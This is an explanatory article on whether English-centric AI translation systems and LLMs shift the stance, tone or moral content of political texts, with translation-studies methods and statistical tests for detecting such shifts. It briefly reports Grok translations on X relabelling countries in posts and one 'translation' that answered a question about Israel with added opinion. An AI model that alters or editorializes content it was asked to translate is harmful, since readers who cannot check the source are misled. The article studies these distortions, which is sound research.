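# Do English-centric AI models change the political and moral content of texts they translate?

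## What would it mean for a translation to change a text's politics or morals?

People now routinely read about politics abroad through machine translation, which uses software to turn text in one human language into text in another. The social network X now uses its AI model, Grok, to translate foreign posts automatically. Mendès France (2026) recounts in *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* that Elon Musk announced the feature in late March 2026 and X extended it worldwide a week later. Readers who do not know the original language cannot check the translation.

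People write posts, speeches and news reports to accuse, praise and take sides as well as to inform. A translation can get every fact right and still change the accusation, the praise or the side taken. Researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems change these in a consistent way, and whether they do so because they learned mostly from English. Answering these questions requires a rough idea of how the systems work and a fairly strict definition of what counts as a change.

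### How the systems translate

A neural machine translation system, such as DeepL, is a neural network trained specifically to translate. It learns from millions of sentences, each paired with a translation (a parallel corpus). According to *How neural machine translation works* (Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez, 2022), the system turns a sentence into numbers, adds and multiplies these with thousands or millions of other numbers, and produces a sentence in the other language.

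Two modules share the work. The encoder represents each word of the original as a list of numbers and adjusts the list to the surrounding words, so that "bank" gets different numbers near "river" and near "loan". The decoder then builds the translation word by word. At each step it gives every candidate word a probability, which depends on the original sentence x and on the words already in place. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

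P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The probabilities come from the corpus, so they reflect the habits of the human translators who produced it. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, gave DeepL an English story in which a boy "tilts back his head". In the German translation, the boy throws his head back (*wirft*). When Sharkey changed the boy to a girl but kept the English verb, the girl in the translation lays her head back (*legt*).

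A large language model (LLM) is a general text generator that can translate when asked. In pretraining, its first and longest training stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of which is not arranged as translations. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) used a minimal prompt to obtain translations: the name of the source language, a colon and the text, then on a new line the name of the target language and another colon. The most likely continuation is a translation. The formula above still holds, with the whole prompt in place of x, but the probabilities now reflect everything the model was trained on, and paired sentences are a small part of that.

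Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its openly released Llama models, describes one such procedure. Annotators compare two responses to the same request and record which is better and by how much. Meta uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The main model produces between 10 and 30 responses to each request, and Meta trains it on the one that scores highest. Meta then uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind and less likely to produce the rejected kind. Meta ran this cycle six times and also built in safety measures at this stage.

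Post-training makes the model follow the instruction "translate this", but it also shapes the model's tone, its caution and how readily it refuses. Conventional neural translation systems have no comparable stage. Sharkey therefore looks for ideology both in the texts a system learns from ("mass ideology") and in what developers add afterwards ("elite ideology").

The two kinds of system also fail differently. According to the research review in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), neural systems translate sentence by sentence, often render idioms literally, and favour whichever dialect or level of formality their data over-represents. LLMs use the whole document, and users can steer them with examples, but they have lagged behind in languages with little training text.

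Overall, general-purpose models have caught up with systems built for translation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranks entries in the field's annual competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 came second and third for English to Kannada, behind a small translation system. *North Small Translate* (2026) described an older standard test set as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the 2026 set as significantly harder.

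A current system may also choose among translations in several rounds. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had an LLM write a series of candidate translations, then had LLM judges compare them in pairs and vote. If the judges favoured milder wording, the reader would get a milder translation.

### What "English-centric" means

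An English-centric model is trained mostly on English text, whatever other languages it can handle. Llama 3.1 is the usual example because Meta published its proportions. Lerner and Yvon put English at 92% of its pretraining data and 97% of its post-training data, or 75% and 82% "when excluding code".

The lower pair of figures counts code in the total. Meta reports that 8% of the pretraining tokens were multilingual and 17% were computer code, which leaves 75% for English. Without code, English makes up about 90% of the pretraining tokens and, by the same calculation, about 96% of the fine-tuning examples. Any tone the annotators rewarded was also rewarded mostly in English, since 82% of their comparisons fell under general English and 5% under other languages.

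Most developers publish nothing so detailed. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages in the training data of openly released models by having each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and measuring the mix of languages in the output. They estimated that English makes up 92.3% of the training data for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, against 43% of CommonCrawl, a large public copy of the web. Even for two models that Japanese developers trained with a great deal of Japanese text, the estimates were 63.4% and 73.7%. By the definition above, all of these models are English-centric, so the useful question is usually how English-centric a model is.

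### One sentence, four translations

The source text is the text to be translated, and the target text is its translation. Normative content is the part of a text that judges, blames, praises, prescribes or takes a side. Stance is a narrower term for whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a party or a law. A shift is any difference in meaning, tone or emphasis between the source text and the target text.

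Take an invented German sentence: *Das Regime ließ die Demonstranten niederknüppeln, und wer dazu schweigt, macht sich mitschuldig.* Here are four ways to put it into English.

| Version | Target text | Words that make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The regime had the demonstrators clubbed to the ground, and anyone who stays silent about it shares the guilt. | None |
| Softened | The regime had the demonstrators dispersed by force, and anyone who stays silent about it bears some responsibility. | "dispersed by force" for the clubbing; "some responsibility" for guilt |
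| Reframed | The government had the rioters clubbed to the ground, and anyone who stays silent about it shares the guilt. | "government" for *Regime*; "rioters" for *Demonstranten* |
| Moralized | The regime had the demonstrators clubbed to the ground, and anyone who stays silent about it shares the guilt. Violence is wrong, whichever side commits it. | The whole last sentence |

Softening weakens a judgment, insult or accusation. Reframing, as used here, changes how an actor or event is presented by giving it a different label. Moralizing adds a moral judgment, warning or disclaimer that is not in the source.

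The categories overlap. Replacing "regime" with "government" changes the label and also softens the tone, and the extra sentence in the moralized version suggests that two sides are guilty where the German accuses one. A translation can also change a text considerably without reversing its stance. The softened version still opposes the regime, so a method that only classified texts as for or against would miss the change. Finer scales help somewhat. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses a five-point scale, on which 3 means neutral or balanced, 4 means overwhelmingly negative about the subject, and 5 means exclusively negative.

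The faithful version also contains shifts. English has no everyday single verb for *niederknüppeln*, and *mitschuldig* could have been translated as "complicit", which sounds cooler and more legal. Two good translators would disagree about such choices. Every translation contains some shifts, so a single one proves very little.

### Error, poor quality and lean

Translation errors create a directional shift when they lean one way over many texts instead of cancelling out. Suppose a system translates 1,000 angry sentences and makes 40 milder than they should be and 40 harsher. Those 80 translations are misleading, but the set as a whole is no milder or harsher than the original, so this is random error. If 70 came out milder and 10 harsher, the number of errors would be the same, but anyone who read all the translations would think the writers were calmer than they were.

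*Stance Drift* (2026) has a convenient way to record the difference, although it studies a chain in which one person has a model write an argument and another uses a model to extract the stance from it. The paper presents its results in a transition matrix, with the stance the sender intended on one axis and the stance the receiver recovered on the other. The diagonal cells count the cases where the stance stayed the same. The other cells add up to the total drift, and an imbalance among them would indicate a lean.

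Translating some texts less well than others is another separate problem. Lerner and Yvon translated European Parliament speeches between 21 languages and found that speeches by the large parties, left and right, were translated better than those by outsider parties. That is unfair, but their measures score how close a translation is to a human one, so a low score doesn't show whether the speech became milder, harsher or garbled.

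A translation can also change a text's politics without moving it left or right, by changing which country it is about. The Spanish fact-checkers of Maldita.es tested X's translations in August 2026. Their *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026) describes a viral post, with a video of an alleged clash with police, that opened with a Spanish flag and the words "En España". The French translation opened with a French flag and "En France", and the Italian one with an Italian flag and "In Italia". In another post, "a Spanish woman" became an Italian one. Several of the altered posts attacked immigration, so the change gave readers a grievance about their own country. Maldita.es collected only a handful of cases, too few to show how common this is, but in all of them the translation changed the reference to the reader's own country.

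### Translating and answering

Much of what people cite as evidence of political bias across languages comes from models answering questions rather than translating texts. The Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* project puts the same question to models in several languages and compares the answers. In September 2026, Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian when asked in Ukrainian but rejected the label when asked in French, where its answers used a narrower meaning of the term. On two questions about US elections, the project confirmed no meaningful difference between languages for any of seven models.

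Findings of this kind describe what a model writes when it has no source text to follow, whereas a translation can be checked against its source. A model could judge a party differently in two languages and still accurately translate other people's judgments of it. It could also judge the party the same way in both languages but mistranslate those judgments, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

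Lerner and Yvon point out that some researchers who survey models in many languages use machine translation to prepare the questions, so a translation error may be mistaken for a difference of opinion.

Sometimes a model answers a question it was asked to translate. A Spanish post on X with over four million views asked what people thought of Israel. According to screenshots and videos shared by several users, the English "translation" contained an answer that called Israel a resilient nation with a rich history and urged empathy and dialogue on all sides. When Maldita.es tried the same post later, the error no longer appeared.

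### What the claim would have to show

"English-centric models shift normative content" is really three claims, and the evidence has to support each of them.

A translation changes a text's politics or morals only if it shifts them further than the change of language would force any translator to. The best comparison is with competent human translations of the same text, since human translators also soften and reframe. Researchers look for shifts by reading closely or by running statistical tests on thousands of texts.

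The shifts must have a consistent direction, and much of the evidence is weak on this point. Sharkey edited German sentences about the two main US parties until they matched except for the political keywords, then translated them with DeepL. In the translations, Democrats were "in favour of social change", while Republicans "advocate social stability". Sharkey argues that the second wording stresses right-wing agency and makes the left's position look more natural, which would be a bias to the left. The wording does differ, but the political interpretation rests on two such pairs of sentences, and another reader could hear "advocate" as the more dignified verb. To establish a lean, researchers would have to state in advance which wordings favour which side, and then also count the cases that go the other way.

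Finally, the change must be linked to English. In February 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK found that its automatic Chinese subtitles, which ran on Google's AI, had used the Chinese name, Diaoyu, for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK shut down automatic subtitles in nine languages, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) records a similar complaint in South Korea that year, when Google Translate rendered Dokdo, the Korean name of another disputed territory, as the Japanese "Takeshima". Both are good examples of reframing because each label takes a side in a territorial dispute, but it is hard to see English norms behind either.

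One could convincingly link a political or moral lean to English by giving the same texts to models trained on different shares of English and finding that the lean grows with the share. *I play of the cello* (2026) makes a roughly similar comparison for grammar. It measures how strongly models prefer a language's own constructions, and how far the models agree on which cases are easy or hard. English-centric models agreed closely with one another, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement), but less with other models, with correlations of about 0.36 to 0.64. This result cannot be assumed to hold for politics. The comparison is also harder to make for political texts, because two models rarely differ only in their share of English. Llama and Qwen, for example, also differ in their developer, their post-training and their country's rules about political speech.

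## How do translation scholars detect an ideological shift?

For translation scholars, an ideological shift is a change in how a text assigns blame, praise or authority that the differences between the two languages did not require. Scholars look for these shifts mostly by close reading, but they disagree about whether to examine the wording, the publisher, the story the text tells or the translator's loyalties. They had compared texts with their translations for decades before language models could translate, and they developed their methods to study people. Because people have motives, some of what scholars look for has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

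### From marking translations to describing them

Gideon Toury argued in *Descriptive Translation Studies and Beyond* (1995) that researchers should describe what translators do, rather than ask whether a translation is good, as critics used to. In his method, researchers start with a text that its readers accept as a translation and find out what place it has in the readers' culture. They then pair each stretch of the translation with the source text it replaces and note the differences. Finally, they look for patterns and infer the norms that the translators followed.

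Toury separates obligatory shifts, which differences between the languages make unavoidable, from optional ones. He counts only a regular pattern of optional shifts as a finding. For example, if a publisher's translators soften insults in forty speeches, they are probably following a norm. Toury also proposed a "law of growing standardization", by which translators tend to replace unusual wordings with habitual ones. Insults and slogans are often unusual wordings, so a translator may replace them with more ordinary ones out of habit, without a political motive.

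Other scholars put more weight on the interests a translation serves. Theo Hermans, in the introduction to *The Manipulation of Literature* (1985), argued that every translation manipulates its source to some degree and for some purpose. André Lefevere, in *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), treated translation as a form of rewriting, alongside editing, criticism and compiling anthologies. Rewriters depend on patrons, the people and institutions that can help or hinder a book. Lefevere therefore also looks outside the text, and counts a shift as a finding when it fits what the patron, the market or the ideology of the time required.

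His best-known case is Anneliese Schütz's German translation of Anne Frank's diary. Frank wrote in Dutch that there was no greater enmity in the world than between Germans and Jews. Schütz changed "Germans" to "these Germans", which narrows the accusation from a nation to some of its members. She explained that a book meant to sell well in Germany should not insult Germans. Analysts rarely have such direct evidence, because translators seldom state their motives.

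### How far translators intervene, and from where

In *The Translator as Communicator* (1997), Basil Hatim and Ian Mason use the word "mediation" for the extent to which translators feed their own knowledge and beliefs into a text, and they grade it as minimal, partial or maximal. To grade a translation, they look at word choice, at who does what to whom, and at whether the links between sentences survive. Suppose a speaker says "betrayal" five times and the translator varies the wording with "disloyalty" and "breach of trust". Each choice is defensible, but the emphasis created by the repetition is lost. They look for tendencies that build up over a whole text, which an analyst who checks one sentence at a time would miss.

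Mona Baker starts from narratives, the stories people tell about who did what to whom and why. Baker (2007), in *Reframing conflict in translation*, explores how translators and interpreters "accentuate, undermine or modify" the contested parts of such stories. Baker's book *Translation and Conflict* sets out four ways to do this:

- Temporal and spatial framing places a text in a new time or setting, where readers connect it with a different dispute. The wording need not change at all.
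- Selective appropriation leaves out or adds material, so that some parts of the story fade and others stand out.
- Labelling chooses the name for a person, place, group or event. The rival names for the Senkaku Islands in NHK's subtitles are labels in this sense.
- Repositioning changes how speakers, readers and the people described stand towards one another, for instance by turning "they" into "we".

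Baker would count a set of choices as a finding if together they support one side's story. Bánhegyi (2009), in *The Translator's Ideology and the Reproduction of Superstructure*, quotes her definition of framing as "strategic moves that are consciously initiated" to present a movement or position in a certain light. A neural network can leave out the same clause that a partisan translator would, but without any strategy. Researchers can therefore use Baker's categories to describe machine-translated text, but not to explain it.

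The choice of texts matters too. *Ethics of Renarration* (Baker and Chesterman, 2008) discusses both what people translate and how they translate it. A website that translated only the most extreme articles from a foreign press could mislead its readers even if every translation were flawless, and comparing the translations with their sources would not reveal the problem.

Jeremy Munday's *Evaluation in Translation* (2012) focuses instead on single words. According to Souza's (2015) review, the book mainly aims to investigate the translator's "intervention and subjective evaluation", and also tests how well appraisal theory serves that purpose. Appraisal theory, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White set out in 2005, classifies the language of evaluation into three categories. Attitude covers feelings, judgments of people's conduct and assessments of things. Graduation covers how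 strongly a writer expresses an attitude. Engagement covers how much room the writer leaves for other views, as in the difference between "the report shows" and "the report claims".

Munday looks for critical points, where an evaluation is most open to change and translators have to decide how to handle it. For example, a translation might turn "he lied" into "the statement was inaccurate", which keeps roughly the same facts but assesses the statement instead of judging the person, so it no longer blames anyone.

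In *Ideology and the Position of the Translator* (2003), Maria Tymoczko argues that translators always speak from a particular position, with their own loyalties, to a particular audience. She therefore rejects the common picture of a translator standing in a neutral space between two cultures. An analyst who follows her compares what the original did for its first readers with what the translation does for its new ones. For example, an opposition politician's attack on her own government is domestic politics, but it becomes foreign propaganda when a hostile country's state broadcaster translates it word for word. Tymoczko would count that as an ideological change.

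### The linguistic markers

These scholars often examine the same features of language, many of which come from critical discourse analysis (CDA). CDA studies how people use language to gain, keep or challenge power. *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation* (Bánhegyi, 2025) takes one of CDA's tenets from the linguists Norman Fairclough and Ruth Wodak: discourse does ideological work by representing society in ways that reproduce unequal relations of power.

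Naming is the most obvious marker. "Invasion" and "operation" can refer to the same event.

Grammatical voice can affect whether the reader learns who acted. The active "police shot three protesters" names the agent, while the passive "three protesters were shot" omits it. A noun phrase such as "the shooting of three protesters" can also omit the agent. In "three protesters died", nobody seems to have done anything.

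Modality expresses obligation and certainty. Writing that a minister "must" resign expresses a stronger obligation than writing that they "should" or "may", and writing that a policy "will" fail expresses more certainty than writing that it "would".

Intensity is how forceful a word or phrase is. It increases from "setback" to "failure" to "fiasco", and adverbs and exclamation marks also raise or lower it.

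Additions and omissions are easy to spot but hard to interpret, because translators also add explanations that foreign readers need. A Hungarian columnist whom Bánhegyi studied calls the prime minister *Őszödi Böszme*, roughly "the oaf of Őszöd". The nickname alludes to a leaked speech, given near the village of Őszöd, in which the prime minister admitted that his government had lied. A translator who explains the nickname to English readers has to decide how to describe the speech.

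### Coding a short passage

To code a translation, an analyst divides it into pairs, gives each difference a marker, asks whether the target language could have kept the original, and records which side gains. Here is an invented passage from a Spanish opinion column:

*El Gobierno ha cerrado doce hospitales rurales. La ministra mintió a los alcaldes y debe dimitir ya. Miles de ancianos abandonados pagarán esta vergüenza.*

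A literal version would read: "The government has closed twelve rural hospitals. The minister lied to the mayors and must resign now. Thousands of abandoned old people will pay for this disgrace." Suppose the published translation reads: "Twelve rural hospitals have been axed. The minister misled the mayors and should consider her position. Thousands of elderly people will pay for this decision, which the government calls necessary."

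| Source text | Target text | Marker | Could English have kept it? | Effect on the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *El Gobierno ha cerrado* (the government has closed) | "have been" | Voice: the agent disappears | Yes | Helps |
| *cerrado* (closed) | "axed" | Intensity: harsher | Yes | Hurts |
| *La ministra* (the minister, a woman) | "The minister" | None: English nouns rarely mark gender | Not naturally | Not counted |
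| *mintió* (lied) | "misled" | Intensity: milder | Yes | Helps |
| *debe dimitir* (must resign) | "should consider her position" | Modality: weaker obligation | Yes | Helps |
| *ya* (now) | Nothing | Omission | Yes | Helps |
| *abandonados* (abandoned) | Nothing | Omission | Yes | Helps |
| *vergüenza* (disgrace) | "decision" | Naming | Yes | Helps |
| Nothing | "which the government calls necessary" | Addition | Yes | Helps |

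The optional shifts in this passage mostly favour the government. Of the eight in the table, seven help it and one hurts it. The translation still criticises the government, so its stance is the same as the original's.

Several of these decisions are debatable. In British politics, telling a minister to consider her position is widely understood as a call for her to resign, so a British coder might see only a change of style where an American coder sees softening. "Must resign now" could also count as one unit instead of two, which would lower the score to six against one. Analysts have to settle such rules before they start, because choosing them during the count would let them reach almost any total they wanted.

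The table also doesn't show the translator's motive. The translator may have wanted to protect the government, or may have worked for a newspaper that avoids the word "lied" for fear of a libel suit. The wording alone isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but Lefevere's questions about patrons and Tymoczko's about loyalties could help.

### Two translators and two parties

Bánhegyi's book reports an experiment with translators. In March 2008 Hungary held a referendum on fees for doctor's visits, hospital stays and university tuition. More than 80% of voters rejected each fee. The result was a heavy defeat for the governing Socialists (MSZP) and a victory for Fidesz, then the main opposition party. For the experiment, Bánhegyi chose two opinion articles about the result, each about 450 words long. One came from *Népszabadság*, a daily that leaned towards the Socialists, and the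 other from *Magyar Nemzet*, which leaned towards Fidesz.

Two professional translators translated both articles into English. Bánhegyi describes one as a Socialist supporter since 1989, with 16 years of experience, and the other as an unpaid Fidesz campaigner, with 13 years. Both had regularly translated for the prime minister's office. Bánhegyi told them that the translations would appear on both parties' English-language websites, to improve the parties' image among foreign journalists. Each translator therefore produced a Socialist and a Fidesz version of each article, eight translations in all.

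The pro-Socialist article discusses what would happen if the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, failed. In Bánhegyi's literal rendering, "then he will have to go", and this would be "the failure in his activity as Prime Minister". The translators wrote:

| | For the Socialist website | For the Fidesz website |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist translator | "they will have to resign"; "the end of his career as a prime minister" | "they will have to go"; "his fiasco as prime minister" |
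| Fidesz translator | "no other choice but to resign"; "would indicate his failure" | "no other choice but to step down finally"; "will indicate his failure" |

Both translators were harsher in the Fidesz version. In the second row, "finally" is an addition, and the change from "would" to "will" is a shift in modality. The rows also differ in that the Fidesz supporter wrote "no other choice" even for the Socialists. Bánhegyi concludes that this translator put his own convictions into the text regardless of what the client expected.

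Both translators softened the article hostile to Gyurcsány when they translated it for the Socialists. According to Bánhegyi, the Hungarian text describes the prime minister as having thrown everything, without success, into the fight against repealing the fees. One translator, who had campaigned for Fidesz without pay, wrote for the Socialist website that the prime minister "had been strongly opposing the repeal". This version omits the desperation and the failure and keeps only the firm position. The translator made Fidesz's opponent look better because the Socialists were his client.

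Across all eight texts, Bánhegyi found that the translators left the arguments intact but changed the vocabulary, usually to suit the client's ideology. An analyst who checked only whether the arguments had survived would have missed these changes. The finding is consistent with his earlier pilot study, in which he checked whether two translators with opposing views had kept the structure of an argumentative article (the order of situation, problem, response and evaluation). Their ideology did not seem to affect the structure.

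Bánhegyi's design partly built in the main result, because he had asked both translators to confirm that they would write a separate version for each client. They told him they had already meant to do so, which makes the result less artificial but does not show what they would do for a client with no political interest. Bánhegyi also writes that translators let their own politics show "if and only if" the client shares them, but by his own account the phrase "no other choice" in the Socialist version is a counterexample.

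Some of his readings look doubtful when checked against the Hungarian. He treats "at least try" in one Fidesz version as an addition that makes Gyurcsány look incapable, but the source contains *legalább*, "at least", which the other versions omitted. He also thinks the verb "motioned" makes the country's president sound dignified. The Hungarian verb *int* can mean either to wave or to caution, and the translator may have picked the wrong sense.

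### Other evidence on human translators

Bánhegyi reviews many other studies, most of which also found shifts. Loupaki (2010) compared four English newspaper articles with their Greek translations and found that translators sometimes reproduced, erased or introduced ideological conflicts, typically in line with the publisher's ideology. Valdeón (2007) examined BBC and CNN stories in English and Spanish. The content stayed the same, but the translations reordered paragraphs, added and omitted material, and replaced terms with non-equivalent ones. Simo and Ahmed (2023) interviewed ten translators of political media texts from English into Kurdish. The translators described pressure from their agencies' ideological expectations and also knew ways to reduce bias.

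Human translators sometimes strengthen a text's message rather than soften it. Zhang and Pan (2017) compared three public notices about SARS in Macao with their English translations, and found that the English expressed stronger obligation and more authority. Alghamdi (2014) found that two Arabic translations of an English book amplified its ideological content, partly through loaded words. In *Translation as a Political Act*, Seresová (2025) examined Slovak translations of German political statements for changes in vocabulary, framing and modality, and concluded that the shifts were not ideologically neutral.

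These studies show that human translators shift the ideology of political texts, but not how often. Researchers tend to choose texts where they expect ideology, such as coverage of wars and referendums, and a study of 500 faithful translations would be hard to publish. Researchers also disagree about the causes. Keshavarz and Zonoozi (2011) compared three English political books with their Persian translations and found that the translators' own views appeared in the text, whereas Bánhegyi found that translations usually reflected the client's views rather than the translator's.

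### Why machines should face a human comparison

Human translations of the same text show how much translation ordinarily shifts it, both because differences between the languages require changes and because some changes are normal practice in the target language. They also show what readers would probably have read without machine translation.

A single human translation is a poor basis for comparison, however, because it reflects one person's choices. Suppose ten translators work on the Spanish column above and four of them write "misled" for *mintió*. A system that also writes "misled" would not be unusual. But if it chose the milder verb for nine out of ten accusations of lying, and the human translators did so for four out of ten, it would be softening the accusations more than they do.

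The human translators also need a task comparable to the machine's. Bánhegyi's volunteers wrote for political parties, while someone who pastes an article into DeepL doesn't name a client. Translators working for a publisher without a stake in the dispute would make a fairer comparison. Researchers should also ask whether the translators started from a machine's draft, as many professionals now do, because the "human" reference may then contain the same shifts it is supposed to reveal.

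Bánhegyi's design would suit LLMs well, because a prompt can name a client. Researchers could ask a model to translate each article for the Socialists, for Fidesz, and without naming a client. The first two versions would show how far the model adapts to a client. The third would show its default, which matters more for detecting a built-in political lean.

Even if a machine shifts texts no more than human translators do, the effects may differ. Newspapers with opposing politics employ different translators, and some of their shifts offset each other across a country's press. When one system translates for everyone, any slant it has reaches all its readers.

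### Small samples, partisan analysts and forced grammar

Bánhegyi's evidence shows that trained translators can write opposing versions of one text, but two translators and two articles are too few to estimate how often this happens across the profession. An estimate would require more texts and more translators, both selected at random. Researchers would soon have too much text to read closely and would need to automate the measurement.

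The analyst's own politics are harder to deal with. Someone who expects bias and knows which party paid for a translation will find meaning in small differences. Bánhegyi concedes that no CDA analysis can fully exclude subjectivity, and he used no statistical or other method to validate his readings. The usual reply is to have several coders work independently, preferably with different politics and without knowing who produced each translation. Researchers then calculate how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

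κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 70 of 100 optional shifts as favourable to the government and 30 as not, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, a much weaker result than "80% agreement" suggests. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, since they may share a prejudice, but a low one means that the finding depends on who did the coding.

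Analysts can also mistake a shift that grammar requires for an ideological one. Bánhegyi discusses Károly (2013), who found shifts in Hungarian–English news translation. Károly attributed the shifts that the languages had not forced to differing cultural norms, not to conscious intervention. Bánhegyi accepts that this partly calls his own method into question, because an analyst should first separate out the shifts that the languages cause.

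One of Bánhegyi's own examples may mistake a routine grammatical choice for an ideological one. The Hungarian phrase he renders as "then he will have to go" is *akkor meg menni kell*, literally "then must go", and English translators have to supply the missing subject. Bánhegyi argues that the Fidesz supporter's "they" widened the call for resignation from the prime minister to the whole government. But the Socialist supporter also wrote "they", in both of her versions. Comparing all four translations suggests that "they" was a routine way to supply the subject. The comparison also makes "no other choice" look more significant, since only one of the two translators used it.

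Researchers can also test whether grammar explains a shift by reversing the direction of translation. If Spanish-to-English translations often lose the agent of an action because of a difference in grammar, English-to-Spanish translations should not lose it in the same way, and might even gain agents. If agents disappear in both directions, the translator's habits or caution are a more likely cause than grammar. Researchers can also swap the parties in an otherwise identical passage, much as Sharkey did with Democrats and Republicans. A translator who changes "lied" to "misled" for both parties is softening the text without taking sides, while making the change only for the government favors the government.

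## How can a shift be measured over thousands of texts?

When there are too many texts to read closely, researchers have a program label the stance of each source text and its translation, then test whether more labels shifted in one direction than the other. The statistics are simple, but the labels are harder to trust because a program that is less accurate in one of the two languages can make a faithful translation look biased.

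### Why quality scores can miss a changed stance

Developers usually judge translation systems by automatic quality scores. BLEU, introduced in 2002 and still common, counts how many single words and runs of two, three and four words a translation shares with a human reference translation. It combines the four proportions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, and equals 1 in the examples here. If the reference is "The government must not close the twelve rural hospitals this year" and a system writes "now" instead of "not", the translation still matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four. It scores 0.70, which is very high. "This year the government has to keep all twelve rural hospitals open" has the right meaning but scores 0, because no run of four words matches. Developers compute BLEU over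 whole test sets, where such misleading results partly average out, but the score still gives "not" no special weight.

COMET is a neural network that reads the source, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a human evaluator would give. It recognizes paraphrases much better than BLEU and is more likely to detect a missing "not". But it was trained on ratings of overall quality, which may drop very little when "lied" is translated as "misled". COMET also doesn't show the direction of a shift, since a translation that is too mild and one that is too harsh can get the same score.

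Many researchers compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 as the highest score. Lerner, Cave and colleagues (2025), in *Comment mesurer les biais politiques des grands modèles de langue multilingues?*, explain that this fails for political opinions because ordinary embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. "Liberty is an essential part of democracy" would probably score closer to "Liberty is not an essential part of democracy" than to a paraphrase, because the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words.

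### Stance as something that should not change

The alternative is to pick one property and check whether it survives. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, set out the general idea. Some properties of a text, such as its topic, its sentiment or the apparent age of its author, should stay the same when someone translates or paraphrases it. If p assigns a property to a text and t translates the text, then p is invariant when

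p(a) = p(t(a)) for every text a.

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, apply this to stance. They use "distortion" for a systematic change in a text's subjective properties, and argue that high scores for wording and meaning do not rule it out. No real system would preserve the stance of every text, so they adapt two classical tests to check whether the changes tend in one direction. McNemar's test compares the stance of each text with that of its own translation, while the two-proportion Z-test compares the overall share of texts with a given stance before and after translation.

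Take an invented set of 1,000 texts about a government. A program labels 400 of the source texts "against", and 370 of the translations.

| | Translation against | Translation not against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source against | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Source not against | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test ignores the 910 texts whose label stayed the same. If the system had no lean, each of the other 90 would have been as likely to enter the "against" group as to leave it, like 90 tosses of a fair coin. With b texts leaving and c entering, the test statistic is

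χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about two of a thousand trials (p ≈ 0.002), so the system probably makes hostile texts milder.

The Z-test compares 40% with 37% as if they came from two separate samples of 1,000 texts:

z = (0.40 − 0.37) / √(0.385 × 0.615 × 2/1,000) ≈ 1.4

Here 0.385 is the average of the two shares and 0.615 is 1 minus that average. The p-value is about 0.17, well above the conventional limit of 0.05, so a researcher who ran only this test would report no clear shift. The tests disagree because the Z-test allows for chance differences between the texts in two separate samples, and paired samples have no such differences. The Z-test is therefore more useful when the pairs are missing, such as when an archive kept only the translations of some posts and only the originals of others.

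Had 45 texts moved each way, McNemar's statistic would be 0, because the errors would have no direction.

A p-value also depends heavily on the number of texts. With 100 texts, of which 6 leave and 3 enter, χ² is only 1 and p is about 0.32, although the rates are the same as in the table. With 100,000 texts, of which 4,600 leave and 4,400 enter, p is about 0.04, although the net shift is 0.2 percentage points, too small for a reader to notice. It is more informative to report the share of labels that changed (9% in the table) and the net shift (3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.9).

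Both tests assume that the texts are independent, but political posts often are not. If 30 of them repeat one slogan and the system softens it every time, that slogan alone could produce the whole net shift in the table. The shift would then reflect a problem with one phrase rather than a general lean.

The labels also don't measure the size of a shift. A text that goes from "against" to "for" counts the same as one that goes from "against" to "neutral", and a text that becomes milder but remains hostile doesn't count.

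### Would the test notice a real shift?

A test may find no shift because the system is neutral or because the test is too weak. To tell which, researchers plant a shift of known size and check whether the test detects it. Shafiabadi and Yvon did this with synthetically distorted translations and found that both tests responded to graded levels of stance manipulation.

To illustrate a graded response, we can take a hypothetical set of translations in which 45 labels moved in each direction, and rewrite some of the texts that are still hostile so that they sound neutral.

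| Hostile texts rewritten | Leave "against" | Enter "against" | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 65 | 45 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 95 | 45 | 17.9 | below 0.001 |

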